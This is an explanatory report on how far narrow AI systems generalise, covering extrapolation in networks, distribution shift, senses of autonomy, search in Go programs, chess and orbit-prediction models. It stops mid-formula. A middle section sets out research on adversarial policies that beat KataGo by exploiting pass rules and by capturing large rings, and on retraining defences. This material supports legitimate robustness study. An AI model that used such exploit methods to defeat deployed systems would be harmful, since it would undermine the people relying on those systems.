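# How far narrow AI systems generalise, and what planning, sensing and communication add to them

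## What narrow AI is, and what it means to generalise and to act autonomously

Narrow artificial intelligence is AI that developers build or train for one task or a closely bounded group of tasks, such as playing Go, flying a drone round a race course or predicting the shape of a protein. Its usual opposite is the general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, which learns from broad data and can do many unrelated things. According to *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building artificial general intelligence, a narrow system needs retraining before it can take on a new task, whereas a general-purpose one performs many tasks that nobody explicitly trained it for. Narrow systems can still be powerful. The essay argues that for nearly any well-defined task, engineers could probably construct a score and train a narrow system to beat people at it.

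Definitions differ on where narrow AI ends and general-purpose AI begins. The European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose model by its "significant generality" and its competence at a wide range of distinct tasks. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, look instead at how developers train the model. Task-specific training starts from a task and a set of examples with known right answers. General-purpose training has the model fill in missing parts of the data, typically words in a text, without targeting a particular use. Wang and colleagues still count such a model as general-purpose after someone fine-tunes it (trains it further on a smaller, more specific set of data) to make one kind of prediction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts models that predict structures for diverse classes of molecules as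 general-purpose because people can adapt them to a variety of tasks, though many readers would call these models specialised.

"Narrow" can describe three different things: training data limited to one subject, such as chess games; a trained model that does only one job; or a learning algorithm that works for only one kind of problem. A system can be narrow in one of these senses but not in another. AlphaZero used one learning algorithm for chess, shogi and Go, yet each network it produced played a single game. Language models are trained on broad data and do many jobs, though some people call them narrow because they learn by predicting words.

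*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) proposes another definition: a system is narrow if people have to adapt it when the context changes. By that definition most general-purpose models are narrow too, since engineers keep rewriting their prompts and fine-tuning them, so it is too wide to separate specialised systems from general ones. It is still a useful reminder to check, when a narrow system appears to cope with new surroundings, whether the system adapted itself or its engineers adapted it.

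### A curve inside and outside its interval

A model's training distribution is the range of situations its training data covered and how often each occurred. Out-of-distribution generalisation is good performance on situations that differ systematically from those in the training data.

Suppose a network has to learn y = x² from points between −1 and 4. Many networks consist of ReLU units, simple elements that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, and a network of such units can only draw straight pieces joined at corners. Say its last piece meets the true curve at x = 3 and x = 4. That piece is the line y = 7x − 12. Between those two points the fit is close: the worst error, at x = 3.5, is 0.25. Beyond 4 there are no more corners, so the line simply carries on:

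| x | True value, x² | Line, 7x − 12 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 12.25 | 12.5 | 0.25 |
| 4.1 | 16.81 | 16.7 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 25 | 23 | 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 58 | 42 |
| 20 | 400 | 128 | 272 |

At 4.1, just outside the interval, the line's error is smaller than its largest error inside it. Error need not jump as soon as inputs leave the training distribution, so a test that goes only slightly outside it can look reassuring.

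Real networks behave much like the worked example. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained a ten-unit network on x² over the same interval and measured a largest error of 0.270. With twelve units, raising the number of training points from 5 to 150 cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, mainly because the network placed its corners better. More data of the same kind improves the fit where the data lie but does not make the line bend elsewhere. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that the predictions of an idealised two-layer ReLU network approach a straight line in every direction away from the origin. In their experiments this happened almost immediately outside the training range. Networks of tanh units fail differently, levelling off towards a constant, according to *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*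 (2022).

Networks do not always fail outside their training range. Xu and colleagues found that ReLU networks continue straight-line functions correctly if the training data cover every direction, and that a two-layer network built from squaring units continues a quadratic correctly (a four-layer one does not). Graph neural networks, which operate on nodes and the links between them, found shortest paths in graphs unlike those in training once the designers had built the right non-linear step into them. In these experiments, success depended on whether the model's structure fitted the rule behind the data. Rocha and colleagues make the stronger claim that a model generalises outside its training distribution *only* when it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. This is easiest to defend for curves with a known formula, because it is much harder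 to say what rule a large network trained on games or images computes.

### New combinations, new extremes and new rules

Changes described as "outside the training distribution" vary widely in severity. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) illustrates this with friction and gravity. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward; zero-shot means without further training or examples for the new task.) A simulated robot might train with friction between 0.5 and 1 times normal under normal gravity, and with gravity between 0.5 and 1 times normal under normal friction. Setting both to 0.8 would then give a new combination of familiar values, while setting gravity to 0.2 would go beyond the training range.

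Even the technical definitions of extrapolation differ on such cases. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (2022) compares two. Under the first, a test is extrapolation if it lies outside the region that the training distribution covers. Under the second, it must lie outside the convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that encloses all the training examples. The robot is extrapolating only by the first definition when both values are at 0.8, but by either definition when both are at 0.5.

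When rules or goals change, the right answer to the same input changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, distinguishes two kinds of shift using probabilities. Under covariate shift, the inputs X become more or less common, but P(Y | X), the probability of each answer given the input, stays the same. Under concept shift, P(Y | X) itself changes. If a country moves its traffic from the right side of the road to the left, a driving model's old data now support the wrong manoeuvre. Unless something in the input signals the new rule, the model cannot work it out, however skilled it is at the old task.

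Change can enter in more places when a system acts. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) lists five: the starting state, the observations, the way the system carries out its policy (the learned rule that turns observations into actions), the way the world responds, and the reward. Most of the following driving examples come from the zero-shot survey. A new city changes the starting states, darkness and rain change the observations, an icy road changes how the car responds, and a new destination changes what counts as success. A fault that made the car steer differently from what the policy chose would change how the policy is carried out. Wibowo and colleagues found, in benchmark results and their own grid-world experiments, that the ranking of training methods depended on which component changed.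 Success with one kind of change, such as an unfamiliar city, therefore doesn't show that a system can handle another, such as fog.

Researchers often report a generalisation gap, the average reward in the training situations minus the average reward in the test situations. A policy that acts at random has a gap of about zero because it does equally badly everywhere, so the survey recommends looking first at test performance. In Procgen, a set of video games with computer-generated levels, a policy trains on 200 levels and is then tested on the full range. Because the same generator produces the training and test levels, a good score is evidence that the policy can handle only the mildest kind of novelty.

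### The loop of sensing, planning and acting

Unlike the curve-fitting network, which gives an answer and stops, a racing drone has to act on its answers. A perception module uses the camera image to estimate where the drone and the next gate are. A planner, if there is one, compares possible sequences of actions before the drone commits to any of them. It often uses a world model, an internal representation of how the domain works from which it can work out new cases. The policy then picks the next action, the drone moves, and the cycle starts again with a new camera image. A communication channel adds other machines and people to this cycle. An incoming message is another observation, and an outgoing one is an action that may change what the others do next. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) quotes an older definition of an autonomous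 agent that includes the same cycle, in which the agent acts on its environment "so as to affect what it senses in the future".

The circle matters for generalisation because a system's actions affect which situations it meets. If the drone misjudges a gate by half a metre, it turns late, approaches the next gate from an angle that was rare in training, and may misjudge that one by more. Wibowo and colleagues describe a related problem in policies trained on recorded data, which can choose actions that the records barely cover even though the environment has not changed. Feedback can also reduce errors, because the next image gives the drone a chance to correct its last mistake. A planner may also discard a bad manoeuvre before the drone tries it.

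Several parts of a system contribute to every result, so the success of the whole shows little about any one part. Researchers measure a part's contribution with an ablation, an experiment that removes the part and compares the results. If a drone finishes 90 courses out of 100 with its planner and 88 without it, the planner contributed little. If the drone finishes only 20 without it, the planner was necessary, but perhaps only because the other parts were trained with it and work badly without its signals. A fair comparison therefore retrains the other parts without the planner. It also tests the planner with a cruder policy, because some parts help only in combination with others.

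Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues argue in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013) that autonomy lies in the interaction between the machine, the work and the situation, and is not a component that an engineer can add to a machine. A remote operator who steps in twice an hour is part of the system, and testers who ignore the operator credit the software with the operator's work.

### Three senses of autonomy

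Broadly, autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person choosing or approving each action. Writers use the word in at least three senses, and an argument can go wrong if it switches between them.

In the plainest sense, a system is autonomous if it runs without human input. The EU AI Act uses a similar sense, which *Measuring AI agent autonomy* (2025) quotes as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". This kind of autonomy requires very little intelligence. Bradshaw and colleagues point out that a thermostat has it, within the limits of its job.

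In one sense of the word, a system is autonomous if a person asks for a result and the system chooses the intermediate goals. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) contrasts a system that answers a question and stops with one that selects intermediate steps, acts, examines the result and continues without approval at each stage. Some researchers use a much stricter definition, reserving "autonomous" for machines that generate their own goals.

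In one sense, autonomy is permission to act, which comes from outside the machine. Bradshaw and colleagues recount that NASA's early Mars rovers could have done more alone, but the agency feared the cost of a failure and had a large team of engineers direct them closely. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, notes that a robot able to work alone in a warehouse is not thereby authorised to do so in a care home. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026) gives an example from the software that keeps online services running. A program that investigates faults becomes more capable when it picks its own diagnostic queries, but this does not give it permission to change anything. A much simpler controller may be allowed to carry out one recovery action by itself.

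Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) conclude in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. Developers can make a strong agent ask before every step, or let a weak one do simple sums unsupervised. This seems right about permission, but less clearly right about choosing intermediate goals, because allowing a system to choose them is useful only if it is able to.

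Generality is a separate matter again. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate four systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, on efficacy (the power to change the surroundings), on the complexity of the goals they can pursue, and on generality:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (Go program) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
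| Waymo driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Two researchers assigned these scores to systems from 2025 and earlier, using their judgement rather than measurements. The car scores highest on autonomy and efficacy but below both language models on generality, and a different pair of raters seems unlikely to reverse that pattern.

### Two assumptions and four questions

People who write about specialised AI often assume that it is limited by nature and therefore safe. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) gives a typical version of the first assumption, saying that when the context or the required behaviour changes even a little, people generally have to reprogram or reconfigure a narrow system before it works as well as it did. Opponents of artificial general intelligence and some lawmakers hold the second assumption because a bounded system looks easier to test and control.

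Wang and colleagues give the best technical support for the assumption that narrow AI is safe. Evaluators of a task-specific system have a clear target, can hold back examples with known answers, and can repeat one another's tests. But this argument holds only if the model always operates on the kind of input the evaluators defined. If the system generalises further than its makers expected, or someone connects it to a planner and a set of motors, the tests no longer cover what it does. Limited ability also doesn't make a system safe if it is permitted to act beyond that limit. Bradshaw and colleagues call it over-trust when a machine operates freely in a situation that exceeds its capabilities.

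Whether the two assumptions hold is a question about particular systems, and four questions make those systems comparable:

1. What did the developers train the system on?
2. How did it perform outside that training, and what kind of change did the test involve?
3. What did the added modules, such as a planner, sensors or a communication channel, change?
4. Who or what let the system act without a person?

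## Go programs: a trained network joined to look-ahead search

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 × 19 grid, each trying to surround more of the board. It has exact rules and a clear winner. The strongest Go programs combine a neural network with a planner that looks ahead by trying out moves, and researchers can run the two parts separately. One of these programs, DeepMind's AlphaGo, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, in March 2016. DeepMind, an AI company, announced a simpler and stronger successor, AlphaGo Zero, in October 2017.

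### How the network and the search work together

In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe a single network with two outputs. Its input is the current position, the seven before it, and whose turn it is. One output is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing, which estimate how good each move is. The other is a value between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win), which estimates the result for the player to move.

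A program could simply play the most probable move. AlphaGo Zero instead runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which builds up a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each round of the search, called a simulation or a visit, has three steps:

1. Starting from the current position, the search moves down the tree, choosing the move with the highest score at each position.
2. When it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates that position once, producing a value and a new list of move probabilities.
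3. The search carries the value back up the path and updates the average value and the visit count of every move on it.

The score in step 1 is

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move, P is the probability the network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. The total is the number of visits to all moves available in that position, and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for moves to which the network gave a high probability but which the search has rarely tried.

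Suppose there are two candidate moves, the search has made nine visits so far, and c is 1:

| | Move A | Move B |
|---|---|---|
| Network's probability, P | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Visits, N | 8 | 1 |
| Average value, Q | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Bonus | 0.7 × 3 / 9 = 0.23 | 0.3 × 3 / 2 = 0.45 |
| Score | 0.43 | 0.50 |

The search tries B next because it has visited B only once, even though A has the higher probability and the better average. Suppose the new position is bad for the player and the network values it at −0.35. B's average drops to −0.15 and its score to about 0.17, so the next visit goes to A. If the network had missed the danger and valued the position at +0.65, B's average would have risen to 0.35 and its score to 0.67, and the search would have tried B again. The search can correct the network's initial assessment of a move, but it mostly does so using values from the same network. The rules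 provide an independent result only where a line of play reaches the end of the game.

During training, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 of these simulations for each move, which took about 0.4 seconds. At full strength, it played the move with the most visits.

### Playing strength with and without search

According to DeepMind (2017), earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned from thousands of games between human amateurs and professionals. AlphaGo Zero started from random play and learned only from games against itself. It used the search to choose every move, and each finished game then supplied two lessons. Training pushed the network's probabilities towards the share of visits that the search had given each move, and pushed its values towards the actual result. In symbols, training reduced

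(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small penalty on large weights, where z is the result (+1 or −1), v the predicted value, π the visit shares and p the network's probabilities. Since the search usually finds better moves than the network alone, the network was always copying a stronger player than itself, and each improvement gave the next search a better starting point. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0.

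Silver and colleagues then trained a larger network for 40 days and measured its Elo rating with and without search. On the Elo scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The network alone, playing its most probable move, scored 3,055. With search and five seconds per move, the program scored 5,185. The gap of 2,130 points implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000. Nobody played that many games, so this figure is best read as a sign of a very large gap.

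Planning makes a strong player much stronger, but how strong it becomes depends on the quality of the network. Even without search, the network was nearly as strong as the 2015 version of AlphaGo (3,144 points), which had its own search and had beaten the European champion Fan Hui. In a separate test, the same search was run with four different networks, all trained on the same games. Switching to a more modern type of network added over 600 points, and producing the probabilities and the value from one network instead of two added about 600 more.

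The comparison understates what planning contributed, because the network that scored 3,055 played without search but had learned by imitating it. The same caution applies to the chess networks in the next section, which also play without search.

### One algorithm, a new network for each game

DeepMind's next program, AlphaZero, used one algorithm, one network design and almost identical settings for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*). For each game, the researchers supplied the rules, a way of encoding the board and moves, and an amount of random exploration scaled to the usual number of legal moves. In matches of 100 games, AlphaZero lost none to the chess program Stockfish and eight to the shogi program Elmo, and it won 60 against the three-day version of AlphaGo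 Zero.

In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues credit its network with focusing the search on the most promising lines. This fits the picture of an amplifier, since better guidance made up for far less search.

Each AlphaZero network still plays only one game, because the researchers trained a separate network for each game from random weights. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well.

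MuZero, which followed in 2019, removed the need for engineers to supply the rules that AlphaZero's search uses to work out what position follows each move. It uses a learned world model instead (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*). One function turns the board or the screen into a list of numbers. Another takes those numbers and a possible action, and predicts the next list of numbers and any immediate reward. A third produces the move probabilities and the value. The numbers need not resemble a real board, because the model is trained only to predict moves, values and rewards accurately. The program still receives the list of legal moves for the actual position, but not for the positions it predicts during the search.

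MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength in Go. It also beat the previous best learning program in 42 of 57 Atari video games without being given a simulator to plan with. It still had to be trained separately for each game.

Schrittwieser and colleagues also tested what planning contributes during training. They trained a network the same size as MuZero's to play the video game Ms. Pac-Man, using a standard method without search. It learned more slowly than MuZero and levelled off at a much lower score. The test also changed the training objective, so it does not completely isolate the effect of planning, but it supports the view that search improves the network as well as the final choice of move.

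None of these programs needs a person to approve its moves. People choose the game, the opponent and the time limit, and the program can then only make legal moves or resign. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel could therefore give AlphaGo a middling score for autonomy and a very low one for its power to change its surroundings.

### An attacker that beats KataGo but loses to amateurs

KataGo is a free, open-source Go program that learns by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. It is far stronger than any human, and players use it as a training partner and to analyse their games. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program specifically to defeat it, as described in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023; first version 2022).

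The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of those games. In its look-ahead search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas a self-play program uses its own network to predict its opponent's. The researchers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its internal weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game to KataGo and learn little, so they started it against early, weak versions and moved it on to stronger ones, with more search, as it improved.

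The first successful attacker exploited the scoring rules that KataGo used. Under these rules, a player earns no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even stones that human players would regard as lost. The attacker left such stones in KataGo's territory and KataGo passed too early. The attacker then passed as well, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and this attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

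A new attacker trained against the patched program found a much more serious weakness. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo does not defend the ring in time, and loses the game when the ring is captured. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

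| KataGo's search per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (patched version) | 100% | 1,048 |
| 4,096 visits (patched version) | 95.7% | 1,052 |
| 4,096 visits | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million visits | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million visits | 72% | 50 |

The attacker is not a good Go player, and human amateurs beat it. Its training took substantial computing power, about 14% as much as KataGo's, but it learned mainly to exploit KataGo's mistakes. It won only 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs that it had not trained against.

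Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. Pelrine won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server, and even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Pelrine also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the method against several leading programs.

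This is a covariate shift, as described in the previous section, because the attacker makes a rare kind of position common. The attack also counts against the argument that narrow systems are easy to test. Go has a single task and an exact score, and KataGo had been in public use since 2019, yet Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. Ordinary matches measured how well KataGo played against opponents who were trying to play good Go.

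### Retraining against the attack

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. The original attacker later lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that used only 32 visits per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of games against that version at 4,096 visits per move, still by capturing rings.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, followed this up by testing later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. KataGo's December 2023 network had received more than twice as much of the special training as the May 2023 version, yet a new attacker won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits per move. KataGo's developer added positions from this attack to the training data. Another attacker then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network at 65,536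 visits per move.

The researchers also found a weakness unrelated to rings. One attacker set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones and could not recapture, because Go forbids repeating an earlier board position. The attacker won 91% of games against KataGo at 512 visits, which is enough search for superhuman play, but it did less well than the ring attacks when KataGo searched more.

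The researchers' first defence was an arms race of nine rounds, in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. With at least modest search, each new version of KataGo usually beat all the attackers it had already faced. The last attacker still won 42% of games against the final version at 65,536 visits. The researchers also trained a new attacker from outside the arms race, using less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defence had made some attacks much harder.

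For their other defence, Tseng and colleagues tested whether the weakness comes from KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbouring patches. KataGo's developer had suggested that such a network learns a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that the rule fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program that uses a vision transformer, which does not depend on local patches in the same way. With enough search, the program reached the level of top human players, but a newly trained attacker still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits. The original attacker, trained only on KataGo, won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits.

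This makes the convolutional design an unlikely explanation. The researchers suspect self-play, because a program that only plays opponents like itself may never encounter positions that expose a bad rule. They suggest training against a wider range of opponents, or letting the program keep learning while it is under attack. The experiments have not yet shown whether training on a large enough set of attacks would remove the weakness. KataGo learned to stop each fixed attack fairly easily, but it did not learn the general lesson about rings, which human players can explain to a novice.

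These win rates are for networks from 2022 to May 2024, and later versions may do better or worse. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) still cites the original attack on KataGo as an example of how trained game-playing programs fail, and describes a method, MADRID, that searches for such failures without training an attacker.

### Why more search did not remove the weakness

More search helped KataGo, reducing the attacker's win rate from 97% at 4,096 visits to 72% at 10 million. The 72% figure comes from only 50 games. But KataGo still lost most of those games, and 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

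Part of the explanation is that the number of possible lines grows quickly with depth. If every position had three sensible moves, one million visits would be enough to examine every line 12 moves deep, and ten times as many would extend that to only 14. Real searches follow some lines much further, but the network determines which ones. KataGo's search also models the opponent as choosing moves the way KataGo would, so it may spend little time on the odd-looking moves that complete the ring attack.

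Averaging many of the network's values brings the search closer to the truth if some are too high and others too low, but not if they all err in the same direction. If the network rates every position with a doomed ring 0.5 too high, the average is 0.5 too high whether the search evaluates 100 such positions or 10 million. The search corrects for the error only if it reaches positions where the capture is so close that the network evaluates them correctly, and by then it may be too late to save the ring.

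Experiments with MuZero show a related limit in games without an attacker. In Go, its learned model remained as useful as the real rules even when the program searched for 10 seconds per move, about 100 times longer than in training. In the Atari games, more search stopped helping at around 100 simulations per move, and scores declined slightly beyond that. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the learned model was less accurate for Atari than for Go.

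He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, measured this kind of inaccuracy in two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. They had MuZero's model predict the rewards from different ways of playing and compared these predictions with the actual rewards. The predictions were less accurate for ways of playing that differed more from the one that produced the training data. Planning still improved MuZero's results, partly because the network's move probabilities kept the search close to familiar actions, where the model was more accurate.

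That preference for the familiar protects a planner from its model's mistakes, but may leave it vulnerable to an opponent who deliberately plays unfamiliar moves. More search helps when it reaches positions that the network evaluates correctly, or the end of the game, where the rules decide the result. If the network makes the same error in every position the search can reach, searching further mostly makes the program more confident in that error.

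## Models trained on one kind of data: chess games, planetary orbits and storms

KataGo's attackers found its weakness by searching for positions that its training had hardly covered. Researchers have also tested networks trained on chess positions, planetary orbits and weather records. They deliberately left something out of the training data, or asked a trained network a new kind of question about familiar data, and measured what it still got right. None of these networks has a planner, so the results depend on what each one learned from its single subject.

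### Chess positions missing from the training data

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to choose chess moves without looking ahead. They used about 528 million positions from games on Lichess, a free chess website. Each position was labelled with the best move according to the chess program Stockfish, which took about 1.5 seconds on a typical position. The network thus learned to imitate a search program rather than the people who had played the games. It was not given the rules, and it can choose illegal moves.

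Before training, the researchers removed positions that can arise only after a pawn has reached the far side of the board and become another piece, such as positions with three white queens or with two white bishops on squares of the same colour. These made up less than 0.5% of the data. The researchers then tested the network on such positions and on some much stranger ones:

| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish | Whole puzzle solved |
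|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 58.8% |
| Puzzles with the removed kinds of position | 99.6% | 67.7% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | – |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | – |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | – |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | – |
| Boards with 3–15 white knights and 2–4 white rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | – |

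The network's ability to follow the rules carried over to unfamiliar positions much better than its ability to choose good moves. On the unfamiliar puzzles, every illegal move was an attempt to move a pinned piece, which has to stay where it is because it shields its own king. The network made this mistake in only 4 of the 342 positions with a pinned piece.

Agreement with Stockfish is a rough measure of quality because it depends on how many good moves a position offers. A puzzle usually has one, while a starting position has several. In the shuffled starting positions, the network's move was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time, but this means little when either program would consider only about 12 moves. On the boards full of knights, many moves may win, so the 2% figure may understate the network's ability. Mészáros and colleagues still count those boards as a failure to adapt.

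Whole games are a harder test. In Chess960, the pieces on the back row start in a shuffled order, which makes memorised openings useless. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, so Black has to capture every pawn instead of giving checkmate. The network played 100 games of each variant against each of the five weakest settings of Stockfish (levels 0 to 4 out of 20). For Horde, Stockfish was replaced by the same settings of Fairy-Stockfish, a version built for chess variants. In standard chess, the network came third of the six players, 214 Elo points above level 1. In Chess960 it came fifth, 24 points below level 1. In Horde it came last, though it won 107 of its 500 games.

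The researchers also let the network play on Lichess, against people and other programs. Its rating was nearly the same in standard chess (1,550, better than 48.5% of players) and Chess960 (1,571, better than 42.9%). They attribute this to people also relying on memorised openings and patterns, and so also playing worse in Chess960, whereas Stockfish searches for the best move in the same way from any starting position. In Horde the network's rating was 1,178, better than only 8.4% of players.

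About 96% of the network's moves in Horde were legal, but at that rate, if errors were independent, it would attempt at least one illegal move in about four out of five games of 40 moves. It won 76 of 250 games as Black, which has a normal army and a new goal, and 31 of 250 as White, which has an army of pawns and the usual goal. The better results as Black need not mean that it adapted to the new goal, since capturing pieces is usually a good idea in ordinary chess too.

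In the terms of the first section, the network performed well on new combinations of familiar pieces and poorly when the goal changed. Its only input is a description of the current position, so it could not detect the change of goal. Fairy-Stockfish has the rules of Horde built in and can search for moves that achieve the new goal.

### From planetary paths to the law of gravity

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses, which let astronomers predict their positions. Isaac Newton later found a law of gravity from which he could derive Kepler's ellipses and also calculate other things, such as the sun's pull on each planet. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network trained to predict planetary paths would also learn Newton's law.

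Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with Newton's laws and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each next position from the earlier ones. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. This was a mild test, like the one in Procgen, because the same simulator produced both the training and test systems.

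Vafa and colleagues developed an inductive bias probe to find out what the predictions were based on. A network's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to learn when several rules fit its data. To use the probe, researchers give the network a small amount of data on a new task and examine how it fills in the rest.

One of their simpler experiments shows how this works. A counter starts on the first of five squares in a row and can move left, move right or stay. A network trains on lists of moves. The lists "right" and "right, right, left" both leave the counter on square 2, so a network that keeps track of the counter should treat them alike. The probe checks this in four steps:

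1. The researchers assign each square a label, 0 or 1, at random.
2. They fine-tune the network on a few lists of moves, each with the label of its final square.
3. They have the network predict the labels of other lists.
4. They go back to the original network and repeat the process with new random labels.

Two scores summarise the results. The first rises with the probability that the network gives two lists the same label when they end on the same square. The second is based on

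1 − P(same label | different squares)

and falls if the network lumps different squares together. Both are needed, because a network that gave every list the same label would do perfectly on the first. On the scale that Vafa and colleagues use, 1 is perfect and 0 means that the network's answers carry no information about the square.

All the networks trained on the five-square game predicted legal moves 100% of the time, but the type of network made a large difference to their probe scores. The transformer scored only 0.48 and 0.68, while an LSTM, an older design that reads a sequence one step at a time, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

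The results for the board game Othello were worse. After training on 20 million games, the transformer's preferred move was legal about 90% of the time. It scored 0.70 and 0.62 on the probe, while the same type of network with no Othello training scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to predict moves did not make the network more likely to base its answers to new questions on the state of the board.

Vafa and colleagues found a likely reason when they fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board from the list of moves. It often got some pieces wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board were frequently the same as on the real one. The network had been trained to predict the next move, and it needed only part of the board to do that.

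For planets, the relevant state consists of their masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers fine-tuned the orbit network on 100 small datasets whose answers depended only on this state. It often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force of gravity, which follows Newton's law

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

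where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predictions for our own solar system were poor, although the researchers had supplied 1% of the true forces as training data.

Researchers fine-tuned the network further on 10,000 solar systems, then used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, to find the law of gravity its predictions implied. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance. When they gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

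Symbolic regression always returns some formula, so the five results are better evidence that no single law fits the network's predictions than that the network contains five strange laws. The comparison also somewhat favoured the other model, which received the masses directly. The network had to infer them from the paths, and a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path around the sun. Missing information about mass may explain some of the bad predictions, but it would not explain why three formulas leave out distance, which the network could work out from the positions.

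### Two models that predict the same orbit

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the failure came from how Vafa and colleagues had set up their transformer. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, like a word, rather than as a number. It therefore had to learn from the data that neighbouring intervals were close together. Liu and colleagues examined the published network and found that it had learned this only roughly, which would make it hard to calculate distances, let alone forces.

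Their own version used simpler data, with a single planet moving around a fixed sun, and gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. At first, small errors built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. The researchers fixed this by adding random noise to the positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. The network then predicted orbits more accurately than the version with symbols, but still seemed to be fitting ellipses.

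The decisive change was to limit how many past positions the network could use. Newton's laws need only two. If r is the planet's position, a its acceleration towards the sun and Δt the time between observations, then approximately

next r = 2 × current r − previous r + a × (Δt)²

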